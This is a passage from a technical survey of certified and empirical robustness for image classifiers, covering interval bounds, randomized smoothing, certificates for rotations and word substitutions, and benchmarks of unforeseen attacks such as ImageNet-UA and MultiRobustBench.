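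The triangle also loosens in most networks. If error from an earlier layer widens a unit's range from [−1, 1] to [−3, 3], the greatest height of its triangle above the true graph grows from 0.5 to 1.5. The next layer's bounds then include more values that the network cannot produce. A larger budget also loosens the triangle, since it widens the ranges and makes more units unstable.

Wong and Kolter measured how loose the bounds were on a random network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 units, small enough that they could cover the input ball densely with test points. At a budget of 0.05, the true range of one output was 1.81 to 1.85. Layer-by-layer intervals put it between −11.68 and 13.47, a range more than 600 times as wide. The triangle relaxation stayed close to the true range at this budget, but was much looser at 0.25.

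They concluded that such intervals were of little use for robust classification. Later work reversed this judgement. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), interval bounds are at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training. A random network is a poor guide to how tight a bound will be after training, because training on a bound also changes the weights to make the bound tighter. When Wong and Kolter trained an MNIST network with their own robust method, few of its units were unstable, and the bound was much tighter than on ordinarily trained or random networks.

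A tighter bound can be worse for training if its loss is harder to minimise. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes the success of loose relaxations to their smoother and more continuous losses. If a small change in the weights makes the loss jump, the gradient is a poor predictor of how the next step will change the loss.

The advantage depends on the budget, however. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares plain interval training with CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the inner layers and a tighter linear relaxation for the final output. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 60.94% certified accuracy and interval training reached 55.99%. At 8/255, interval training was slightly ahead, with 35.35% against 34.41%. These are the highest certified accuracies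 the paper lists for each method.

### Mixing bounds with attacks

Training on interval bounds alone usually lowers clean accuracy a lot, because the network has to keep every range narrow, including ranges that contain values no input can produce. Recent methods therefore combine the bound with adversarial training. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of two losses:

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}}$$

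The parameter α sets the balance between the upper bound from intervals and the loss on the input that PGD finds. Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives interval training. SABR instead runs PGD and then computes interval bounds over a small box near the input it found. Because the box covers only part of the ball, these ranges are narrower than those for the full ball.

Neither loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the worst-case loss is low. The proof comes from a separate verifier, which runs after training and can spend much longer on each image. The standard method, branch and bound, splits an unstable ReLU into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. The unit is linear in each case, so the triangle is unnecessary. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x), splitting at x = 0 gives a maximum of 0 in both cases,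 which removes the error of 0.5.

If a bound is still too loose, the verifier splits another unit. With unlimited time it always reaches an answer, but each split can double the number of cases. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image and acknowledged that this rules out checking inputs in real time. Kaulen and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds, then found that 100 seconds gave the same trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. For the MTL-IBP networks they checked at 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

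### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table shows some of the best recent results for ReLU networks trained with convex relaxations. De Palma's figures are averages over six training runs. Kaulen and colleagues compare only clean and certified accuracy. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet.

| Images and per-pixel budget | Source | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
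|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | De Palma | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% | – | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | De Palma | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Kaulen and colleagues | 50.98% | – | 35.35% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | De Palma | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Kaulen and colleagues | 39.75% | – | 30.67% |

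De Palma's method adds a term to the mixed loss that pulls the network's internal features towards those of an adversarially trained teacher network with the same design. At 2/255, this raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points and certified accuracy by 0.9. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by about a point, but the change in certified accuracy was within the variation between runs.

Making a network's robustness provable can reduce its accuracy. At 8/255, one teacher scored 78.16% on clean images and 41.62% under AutoAttack, while the certified network trained from it scored 55.13% and 36.80%. However, the verifier certified 35.8% of the first 500 test images for the certified network and none for the teacher. At 2/255, the teacher resisted AutoAttack on 73.26% of images, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500. These failures show only that the verifier could not complete a proof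 in time, not that the teachers are vulnerable. A developer who needs a proof has to accept lower clean accuracy, but the teacher is the better choice for one who only needs to withstand known attacks.

The gap is even wider between the best networks of each kind. At 8/255, the leading network on RobustBench scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, more than twice the best certified figure in the table. Network size explains part of this difference, since certified training usually uses networks with only seven layers.

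Since 2021, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen much more at 2/255 than at 8/255. An interval-trained network from 2021 has 52.85% certified accuracy at 2/255, nearly 12 points below the 64.54% in the table. At 8/255, the same 2021 method reached 34.97%, and the highest score that Kaulen and colleagues list is 35.44%, from 2024. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training, found that networks trained by different methods tend to make mistakes on the same images. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limit at 8/255, because networks designed to limit how fast their outputs can change with their inputs are known to do better at that budget.

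The published scores are also somewhat too high. Researchers commonly tune the settings of certified training on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did so for their main results to keep them comparable. When they tuned on separate images, every method's trade-off between clean and certified accuracy was worse. The certificates remain valid for each test image, but the scores overstate how often the network's predictions on new images can be certified.

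Certified accuracy can also be high when the budget is badly chosen. Kaulen and colleagues' best interval-trained MNIST network has 94.00% certified accuracy at a budget of 0.3 per pixel, but Tramèr and colleagues found changes within that budget that alter the correct label.

According to *Position* (2025), interval and linear relaxations worked only for a limited range of network designs until very recently. Randomized smoothing avoids that restriction. It adds noise to the input many times and gives a certificate that holds with a stated probability.

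### Approximate bounds

Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, propose a much cheaper estimate that avoids layer-by-layer ranges. They treat the network as linear around the original input. For a per-feature budget ρ, the largest amount by which a wrong label k can outscore the correct label y is then about

$$z_k(x)-z_y(x)+\rho\,\big\|\nabla_x\big(z_k(x)-z_y(x)\big)\big\|_1$$

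where z denotes the scores and ∇ their gradient with respect to the input. Putting these estimates into the cross-entropy gives a training loss. A ReLU network is linear in pieces, so the estimate is exact if no unit switches on or off within the ball, but it can be too low if one does.

Suppose the wrong label's advantage is ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.2, and the original x is 0. The ReLU is inactive there, so the gradient is 0 and the gradient-based estimate of the worst-case advantage is −0.2 for any budget, which suggests that the prediction is safe. But with a budget of 1, an attacker can set x to 1 and raise the advantage to 0.3. Interval bounds also give 0.3, so they do not certify the prediction.

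Bertsimas and colleagues compared the estimated loss with the loss that PGD found, using networks trained on 46 small tabular datasets. The estimate was higher in 99% of cases for budgets from 0.0008 to 0.01, 95% at 0.1 and 79% at 1. They suggest that bounding each wrong label separately adds enough slack to offset most of the errors from treating the network as linear. But PGD may miss the worst input, so the estimate may fall below the true worst-case loss more often than it fell below the loss PGD found. Even if the estimate were an upper bound in 99% of cases, it would not certify any input, because we could not tell which inputs were the exceptions.

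The estimate can still be useful for training. On three image datasets, training with it ran at about 56 batches a second, compared with about 4 for training with PGD. On MNIST, the two methods had almost the same accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.1 (96.95% and 96.99%), but at 0.3 training with the estimate gave lower accuracy, 89.96% compared with 93.16%.

Bertsimas and colleagues also derive a true upper bound, which gives certificates, for attackers with a limit on the total change across all features. The allowed inputs form an L1 ball, and at each of its corners a single feature takes the whole change, up or down. The method evaluates a modified network at every corner and takes the largest result. For each wrong label, this requires two evaluations per feature, or 1,568 for an MNIST image. The memory needed limited their image experiments with this bound to small, fully connected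 networks.

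## Certificates for rotation, scaling and other transformations

Norm-ball certificates are little use against rotation. Rotating a handwritten digit by even 10 degrees changes some pixels from black to white, so a per-pixel norm ball that contains the rotated digit must have a radius of 1, the full brightness range, and a ball that large contains every possible image.

The rotated images take up very little of the ball. One number, the angle, determines all 784 pixels, so the images trace a curve as the angle changes. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) points out that many realistic transformations change pixels a lot but have few parameters. One of its tests varied a single parameter, brightness, by a random amount that could shift every pixel by up to 40% of the full range. This reduced an undefended ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to about 20%.

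A box that gives each pixel its own range fits the transformed images better than a ball does. For rotations between −1 and 1 degree, one pixel might stay between 0.2 and 0.5 and another between 0.7 and 0.9. The same angle determines every pixel, but the box treats them as independent, as interval bounds do with values inside a network. The box therefore contains many images that no rotation produces.

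### Bounding each pixel with two lines

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced DeepG, a system that encloses each pixel's value between two straight lines that depend on the angle. It finds the lower line in three steps, and the upper line in the same way:

1. Rotate the image to a few sample angles. Among the lines that never exceed the pixel's value at those angles, choose the one with the smallest average gap below it.
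2. Compute a Lipschitz constant for the gap, which is a limit on how much the gap can change per degree.
3. Divide the angle range into subintervals and measure the gap at each midpoint. Use the Lipschitz constant to work out how far the pixel could dip below the line between midpoints, and lower the line by that amount.

If r(θ) is the gap at angle θ, L is the Lipschitz constant, and N equal subintervals have midpoints m₁ to m_N, then

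$$\min_{\theta}\ r(\theta)\ \ge\ \min_i\ r(m_i)\;-\;L\,\frac{\theta_{\max}-\theta_{\min}}{2N}$$

Suppose a pixel has values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 at −1, 0 and 1 degrees. The lower line is 0.1θ + 0.3, which passes through the first and last values and lies 0.2 below the middle one. No other line that stays at or below all three values has a smaller average gap. Because the sample angles average 0, the average gap depends only on the line's height at 0, and a line higher than 0.3 there would exceed the pixel's value at −1 or 1 degree.

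The line may still be too high between the samples. Suppose the gap changes by at most 0.5 per degree, and its smallest value at the midpoints of ten subintervals is 0.01. Each subinterval is 0.2 degrees wide, so every angle is within 0.1 degrees of a midpoint. The gap can therefore shrink by at most 0.05 from its value at the nearest midpoint, so it is at least 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. Lowering the line by 0.04, to 0.1θ + 0.26, keeps it at or below the pixel's value at every angle from −1 to 1. With 100 subintervals, the gap could shrink by at most 0.005 instead of 0.05.

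At 1 degree, the corrected line gives a lower bound of 0.36, while a box's lower bound for the same pixel is at most 0.2. In a real example from Balunović's team, which used five sample angles between 0 and 45 degrees, the correction lowered the line by 0.10.

A network verifier takes the lines for all the pixels, with the angle as their shared variable, and applies the same kind of ReLU relaxation as for a norm ball. On MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, Balunović and colleagues certified 87.8% of correctly classified images with DeepG and 7.1% with boxes. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, the figures were 77.0% and 0%. They also tried bounding each arithmetic operation in the transformation with its own lines, which loses some precision at every operation. This method certified 14% of images for shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, compared with 90% for DeepG.

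Training affects how much a verifier can prove. For the two-pixel shifts, DeepG certified 12% of images with an ordinary network and 46.5% with one trained on randomly shifted images. Adding adversarial training on a norm ball raised this to 77.0%. Norm-ball training alone reached only 20.2%, but it helps when combined with random shifts because the slack in the pixel bounds acts like noise in the network's input.

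### Super-DeepG

DeepG is slow because it solves a separate linear program for each pixel's lines, then repeatedly splits whichever subinterval might contain the smallest gap. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA removed both bottlenecks. They want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. They prove that the best line touches at least one sample, so their system, Super-DeepG, tries each sample in turn and computes the best slope directly. It also replaces the repeated splitting with a fixed grid of equal subintervals, as in the example above. A graphics processor can then handle all the pixels at once.

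On MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, Super-DeepG certified 98% of images in 0.40 seconds each. The network's clean accuracy was also 98%, so every correctly classified image received a certificate. DeepG certified the same share but took 210.72 seconds per image, partly because it ran on a CPU. On CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, both systems certified 65% of images, and clean accuracy was 74%. Super-DeepG certified 18% of Tiny ImageNet images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network with no special training for rotation.

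Each of these figures is based on 100 test images. If 65 of the 100 receive a certificate, the rate on similar images could plausibly be from about 55% to 74%.

The width of the angle ranges matters more than the number of samples. Super-DeepG certified 98% on MNIST by dividing the 60 degrees into one-degree ranges and using separate lines for each. With 6-degree ranges it certified only 86%, because a straight line approximates a pixel's value poorly over 6 degrees. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses bounds made of several straight pieces and certified 91% with 6-degree ranges, but its published time is 28.3 seconds per image, compared with 1.14 seconds for Super-DeepG at the same width.

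By contrast, a rival tool called FGV uses simple boxes over extremely narrow angle ranges. On an MNIST network trained specifically for it, FGV certified 94.2% of images in about 0.002 seconds each. But when Cohen and colleagues ran it on the CIFAR-10 network, which lacked that training, it certified at most 23% of images, even with ranges of two millionths of a degree and 443 seconds per image.

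### Voting over random rotations

Randomized smoothing turns a vote over randomly altered copies of an input, like the one that Engstrom and colleagues tested, into a certificate. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, draw the rotation angles from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose the winning label has probability at least p_A and every other label has probability at most p_B. If rotations add up exactly, the vote gives the same label for every rotation γ of the input with

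$$|\gamma|\ \le\ \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 30 degrees, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certificate covers rotations up to 38 degrees.

This is because rotating the input by γ slides the normal curve of random angles by γ, but the angles at which the network answers "4" stay where they are. The attacker does best if all the wrong answers lie on the side that the curve moves towards. In that case the correct answers cover every angle up to 1.28σ, a range with probability 0.9 before the curve moves. The curve must slide by 1.28σ before this probability falls to 0.5.

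This argument treats the network as a black box, so it works for any design. Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the program estimates a lower bound from samples. If all of 1,000 rotated copies receive the same label, the program can be 99% confident that p_A is at least 0.995. An unlucky sample could still produce a false certificate. Fischer and colleagues set the overall confidence of each certificate at 99%, and Li's group used 99.9%.

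### The trouble with interpolation

The formula requires a rotation by 10 degrees followed by one of 20 to give the same image as a single rotation by 30. On a pixel grid the two images differ slightly, because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels. Shifts by a fraction of a pixel have the same problem. For example, a shift to the right by half a pixel can be computed by replacing each value with the average of itself and its left neighbour. This turns a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and a second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. But a single shift of the original row by one pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.

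If a program ignores this difference, the vote is only a heuristic, though it can still work well. When Fischer and colleagues rotated CIFAR-10 images by the worst of 100 random angles within 30 degrees, the vote raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 26% to 85%. But they chose the angles to fool the network without the vote, and an attack designed for the vote might lower accuracy more.

To obtain a certificate, they bound the Euclidean distance between the image rotated twice and the image rotated once. They then add random noise to the pixels of each rotated copy and take another vote, so that the copy's label withstands any change of that size. One MNIST digit requires 200 random rotations and 10,000 noisy copies of each, or two million runs of the network.

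Li and colleagues instead place small Euclidean balls along the curve of rotated images. A norm ball can enclose a short piece of this curve well, even though it encloses the whole curve poorly. They rotate the image to closely spaced angles (556 in one CIFAR-10 setting) and use pixel noise to certify a ball around each rotated image. If every image between two neighbouring angles lies inside one of the certified balls, the whole curve is certified. A Lipschitz constant bounds the largest distance between the curve and the nearest ball centre, much as it bounds a pixel in DeepG.

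The table gives certified accuracy for rotation alone.

| Images and largest rotation | Super-DeepG | Fischer and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30° | 98% | 90% | – |
| MNIST, 50° | – | 82% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 10° | 65% | 37% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 30° | – | 22% | 63.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 5° | 18% | – | – |
| ImageNet, 30° | – | 16%, for random rotations only | 30.4% |

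The networks and test images differ between columns, so small differences mean little. Super-DeepG's certificates hold with certainty and the others with high probability. The 16% on ImageNet is a weaker result than it looks, because the certificate formally covers only attackers who pick rotations at random. Computing the worst interpolation error on large images took too long, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error among ten random rotations instead.

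A certificate does not always come with better accuracy under attack. Li and colleagues compared smoothed classifiers with undefended networks, using the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 30 degrees, the smoothed classifier was 69.4% accurate and the undefended network 21.4%. On ImageNet the figures were almost equal, at 37.8% and 37.0%. For scaling by up to 30% on ImageNet, the undefended network did better, with 49.8% against 36.4%.

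### Several transformations at once

Separate certificates for rotation and shifting do not cover an attacker who does both. The images an attacker can produce by combining them form a surface, and most of that surface lies off the two curves produced by rotating or shifting alone.

Estimating the combined effect by adding the separate ones is also risky. Bounja and Sakat (2026) show this for the common bilinear interpolation rule in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*. Part of a pixel's change depends on how far its sampling point moves, regardless of direction. If a rotation moves the point 0.3 pixels left and a shift moves it 0.3 pixels right, it ends up where it began, but adding the separate effects counts a movement of 0.6 pixels. When they searched CIFAR-10 for damaging combinations, they found 51 changed predictions with a formula for the joint effect and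 41 by adding the separate effects. Their formula is an approximation for small transformations and does not provide a certificate.

DeepG bounds each pixel as a function of all the parameters together, so it doesn't have to add up their separate effects. The bounding lines become planes, and the range of angles becomes a box of angles, scales and shifts. But the subdivisions multiply, so dividing each of four ranges into ten gives 10,000 pieces to check. For MNIST digits that an attacker may rotate by up to 5 degrees, scale by up to 5% and slightly change in contrast and brightness, DeepG certified 34% of correctly classified images. Testing a hundred random combinations per image found no failures, so the true share that withstands every allowed combination could be anywhere from 34% to 100%.

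Smoothing makes some combinations easier to certify. Blurring twice with a Gaussian filter is the same as blurring once with a wider one, and brightness changes and whole-pixel shifts also add up exactly if the program fills the image's edges by reflection. For blur, shift, brightness and contrast together, Li and colleagues certified 58.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 32.8% of ImageNet images, though with smaller budgets than for each transformation alone. Adding brightness changes of up to 20% to 30-degree rotations lowered the ImageNet figure only from 30.4% to 26.8%, because brightness adds just one well-behaved parameter.

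### Word substitutions and other finite sets

Word substitutions are discrete, unlike rotations, so the transformation set for text is finite. The defender gives each word a list of permitted replacements, such as "movie" for "film". A 20-word review with five replacements per word has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, which is too many to test individually. But interval bounds can cover all of them at once if the network's first layer sums a contribution from each word.

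Suppose an attacker can change "film" to "movie" and "good" to "decent" in a review. The first layer has one unit for praise and one for criticism, and the lead of "positive" over "negative" is the praise unit's output minus the criticism unit's.

| Word | Contribution to praise | Contribution to criticism |
|---|---|---|
| "film" | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| "movie" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "good" | 2.0 | 0 |
| "decent" | 1.2 | 0.4 |

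The lowest possible praise is 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.3, and the highest possible criticism is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The lead is therefore at least 0.7, which certifies all four versions. The true minimum is 0.8, for "decent movie". The bound is lower because it uses "movie" for praise and "film" for criticism, although the review can contain only one of them. For the 20-word review, the program needs only 120 contributions to find each unit's range, and it can then pass the ranges through the remaining layers as it does for images.

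The certificate covers any combination of listed replacements, but no inserted words and no misspellings outside the list.

When a finite set of transformations is small enough, a program can test every member. Shifting an MNIST digit by whole pixels, up to a distance of 8 pixels, gives only 197 versions. In Li and colleagues' comparison, exhaustive testing certified 98.8% of digits under these shifts and smoothing certified 99.6%. For shifts of up to 20 pixels on CIFAR-10, exhaustive testing certified 65.0% of images and smoothing certified 80.8%. Exhaustive testing is exact for the classifier it tests, so smoothing's advantage must come from producing a more stable classifier, not from a tighter proof.

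### What a certificate leaves out

A rotation certificate covers only the rotations in its set, not a slight shear, a line drawn across the image or a rotation just beyond the limit. *TSS* extends smoothing to transformations that change pixels continuously as a few parameters vary, but someone still has to derive an error bound for each transformation. *GSmooth* (2022) argues that earlier smoothing methods covered only transformations with convenient mathematical properties, and that most complex changes to an image's content had no certificate that worked on large datasets.

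The interpolation rule also helps define the set. DeepG and Super-DeepG assume bilinear interpolation, which blends the four nearest pixels. Another common rule copies the nearest pixel, so values jump as the angle changes and no Lipschitz constant exists. A program can list all the distinct images that this rule produces, but the resulting certificate doesn't cover images made by bilinear interpolation. Neither type of certificate covers an attacker who tilts a printed page in front of a camera, because the resulting image follows neither rule.

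One remedy is to add a small norm ball around every transformed image. Li and colleagues allowed an extra Euclidean change of 0.05 to represent an attacker who performs the transformation imprecisely. For small rotations and brightness changes on CIFAR-10, this lowered certified accuracy from 70.2% to 64.2%. That allowance is small compared with the average of about 0.34 that Fischer and colleagues needed to cover the difference between rotating a CIFAR-10 image once and twice, even after blurring it.

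Certified accuracy on test images predicts what share of new images from the same source the classifier will get right under the permitted transformations, but not which ones. For a norm ball, a program can check each altered input as it arrives, as Wong and Kolter's method does, because the original lies inside a ball of the same size around the altered input. This argument fails for rotations because rotating the altered image back does not restore the original exactly.

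Fischer and colleagues therefore compute the range of values that each pixel of the unseen original could have had. In one example, where the attacker turned a digit by between 23 and 26 degrees, one pixel of the original must have been between 0.73 and 1. They certify the prediction for every original that fits these ranges. On MNIST digits that an attack had rotated by up to 10 degrees, the classifier was right on 82%, and for 81% the method certified that the original would have received the same label. For shifts of up to one pixel, it certified only 59%. Bounding the interpolation error also took about 14 seconds per image for shifts and 0.26 seconds for rotations, because the program could rule out fewer possible originals for shifts.

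## Testing with transformations the classifier was not trained on

A certificate for rotation or a high score against a rotation attack gives no information about robustness to snow or a change of colour. Testers cannot try every possible change, but they can train a classifier on one family of attacks and then test it against others. The result indicates how much protection carries over to unforeseen attacks, at least among those already programmed.

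### Running a held-out test

1. Group the attacks into families by how they change the input, and keep whole families out of training. If a classifier trained on rotations of 5, 10 and 15 degrees, rotating the test images by 12 degrees is not a held-out test.
2. Keep the held-out families out of tuning too. If a developer chooses settings by their score against snow, snow is no longer unforeseen.
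3. Run each attack at several strengths, from barely noticeable up to the point where people start to give a different label.
4. At each strength, search for the most damaging change to the defended classifier itself, with a search that suits the family.
5. Report the accuracy for every family, and give the lowest figure as well as the mean.

Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 80%, 70% and 5% under three held-out attacks. The mean, about 52%, is the expected accuracy if the attacker picks one of the three at random. An attacker who is free to choose will use the third, which leaves accuracy at 5% at most. Accuracy may be even lower, because the attacker can choose a different attack for each input. If the classifier gets 5% of inputs right under the third attack but misclassifies all of those under the first, its accuracy is 0%. A tester can measure this per-input worst case by counting an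 input as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack, as AutoAttack does.

The mean also depends on which attacks the tester includes. Adding an easy attack raises the mean without making the classifier any safer. The minimum can only stay the same or fall as attacks are added, so a minimum over three attack families is not comparable with one over twenty.

Testing an attack at many strengths need not take much longer than testing it at a few. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested each attack at 20 strengths, using a binary search to find the lowest strength that fools the classifier on each image. The search tries a middle strength, then moves down if the attack succeeds and up if it fails. Five tries per image cover all 20 strengths, provided that a stronger attack can make every change that a weaker one can.

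Step 4 matters because testing with random versions of an attack can rank classifiers in the wrong order. Kang and colleagues applied eight kinds of change to ImageNet photographs, first with random settings and then with settings they optimised against each network. With random settings, an ordinary ResNet-50 (a standard image network) classified 55.2% of images correctly on average, and an adversarially trained one 43.2%. With optimised settings, the ordinary network fell to 1.6% and the adversarially trained one to 13.9%.

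Testing with attacks optimised against a different network is also misleading. ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, a small network, kept an average accuracy of 67.7% under attacks computed on a ResNet-50, but only 12.2% under attacks computed on itself. Random search can't always replace gradients either. In another of Kang and colleagues' comparisons, trying 1,000 random settings per image left a mean accuracy of 74.1%, while gradient search reduced it to 7.2%. But for rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues had found that grid search reduced accuracy far more than gradient search, so the tester has to choose a search method for each family of transformations.

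### Comparing a defence with matched training

Low accuracy under an attack can mean that the defence is poor or that no known defence would do well. ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that Kang and colleagues introduced in 2019, originally distinguished these cases through matched training, or training a network on the same attack used in the test. Its first edition had eight attacks: three that limited the change per pixel, the Euclidean distance or the total change, plus elastic warps, JPEG compression artefacts, fog, snow and a striped pattern called Gabor noise. Training a model at each of six strengths per attack gave 48 adversarially trained models, all on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

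For an attack A with strengths ε₁ to ε₆, the score of a classifier f is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(f,A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{acc}(f,A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{acc}^*(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

where acc is the accuracy of f under the attack and acc\* is the best accuracy that matched training achieves at that strength. To take a shorter example with three strengths, suppose f scores 60%, 40% and 10%, and matched training achieves 80%, 70% and 50%. The totals are 110 and 200, so the score is 55. The unforeseen score averages this quantity over the six attacks other than the per-pixel and Euclidean ones, which are the usual choices for training.

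Raising the per-pixel budget in the most common form of adversarial training from 4/255 to 32/255 increased the score against per-pixel attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but reduced the benchmark's unforeseen score from 42.3 to 31.8. A developer who tested only with per-pixel attacks would have chosen the larger budget and gotten less protection against the other attacks on average.

Training on small pixel changes within a norm ball can still protect a classifier against changes that look nothing like them. Training within a Euclidean ball raised the unforeseen score from 14.0, for an undefended network, to 50.7. Scores improved substantially against warps, snow and Gabor noise, but not against fog.

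Because the score divides a classifier's accuracy by that of a network trained at the same budget, a high score can accompany very low accuracy. At 32/255, even the network trained at that budget classified only 12.9% of images correctly. A classifier with 10% accuracy would score 78 at that strength, although the attacker would succeed on nine images out of ten. The raw accuracy therefore belongs in the report too.

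### Nineteen attacks on ImageNet

The enlarged October 2023 edition has 19 attacks. Eight count towards the main score, and the other 11 are for tuning defences. The main eight still include elastic warps, JPEG artefacts, snow and Gabor noise. The four additions overlay rings like wood grain, shift the colours in horizontal bars as a faulty screen might, scatter coloured polygons over the picture ("kaleidoscope"), or make parts of it blocky.

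Each attack is a formula that combines the original image with adjustable numbers, which for snow set the brightness of individual flakes. PGD searches for the most damaging numbers within a fixed limit, just as it searches for pixel changes in a norm ball. The main score is the mean accuracy over the eight attacks at medium strength, without dividing by the accuracy of models trained against each attack.

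Kang and colleagues checked whether people could still recognise the altered images. Four raters labelled each image by choosing from a list, and the majority answer was correct for 95.4% of the unaltered images and 91.2% of the altered ones. For images altered by the screen-fault attack, only 80.2% were labelled correctly and 16% were judged corrupted or ambiguous, so some of the networks' errors under this attack are on images that people cannot recognise either.

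The table gives the mean and the lowest of the eight accuracies for each of seven networks. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer are newer designs than ResNet-50. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on a very large collection of unlabeled images.

| Network and adversarial training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 4/255 per pixel | Mean of eight attacks | Worst of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% (JPEG, kaleidoscope) |
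| ResNet-50, 8/255 per pixel | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% (kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, Euclidean distance 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% (kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-base, 4/255 per pixel | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% (kaleidoscope) |
| Vision transformer, 4/255 per pixel | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% (kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, none | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% (JPEG) |
| DINOv2, none | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% (snow) |

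Networks with similar mean scores can be weak against different attacks. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base and the undefended ConvNeXt-V2-large have mean scores only 3 points apart. ConvNeXt-base scores 39.0% under the JPEG attack and 2.5% under kaleidoscope, while ConvNeXt-V2-large scores 0.0% and 16.1%. An attacker who can try both attacks will therefore defeat either network.

A single attack can also determine which training method has the higher mean. Kang and colleagues recommend Euclidean training over per-pixel training as a baseline because it raised the ResNet-50's mean over eight attacks to 13.9%, compared with 10.0% for per-pixel training. All of that advantage comes from JPEG, where the Euclidean-trained network scored 39.7% and the per-pixel one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the means are 10.2% and 10.4%. The recommendation may still be right, since the first edition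 also favoured Euclidean training, but these two networks are weak evidence for it.

DINOv2 has the highest mean and the highest minimum, but both may be overestimates. Its accuracy under per-pixel PGD fell only from 16.7% at a budget of 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255, which is suspicious because quadrupling the budget should do much more damage. The ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 fell from 46.8% to 23.9% over the same range. When Kang and colleagues switched to two stronger attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2 scored 0.0% at every budget, while the ResNet-50 lost only 3 to 6 points. The eight attacks in the main score also rely on PGD, so a better search might find more failures there too.

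### Worse than guessing

Dai and colleagues ran a larger test on CIFAR-10, with 16 models and nine types of attack. The types were three norm balls, two kinds of warp, two JPEG attacks, a colour shift, and changes limited by an estimate of how different two images look to a person. They ran each type at 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks. Some models were trained on one norm ball and others on three, but none were trained on every attack in the test.

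For each of the 180 attacks, the benchmark divides a model's accuracy by that of a small network trained on the same attack at the same strength. It then reports the average and minimum ratios, multiplied by 100. The highest average was 67.76, and the highest minimum was 3.30. Since the small network's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a minimum score of 3.30 means the model was right on at most 3.3% of images under that attack. Guessing among ten labels is right 10% of the time, so every model did worse than guessing against at least one attack.

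The minimum depends partly on the attack budgets and partly on the attack families. The test goes up to a per-pixel change of 0.1, about three times the usual training budget of 8/255, and a Euclidean distance of 2.5, five times the usual 0.5. Dividing by the result of matched training adjusts for the difficulty of the stronger attacks, but a model trained at a small budget is still at a disadvantage. Among the families, warps were the hardest for the 16 models. Averaged over all 20 strengths, the best score was 38.48 for elastic warps and 50.35 for the other kind of warp.

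The averages also show a clear case of transfer. The second-ranked model trained only on Euclidean changes of up to 0.5, but its average of 65.44 was just over 2 points below the top model's, which trained on three norm balls. Both models used extra data.

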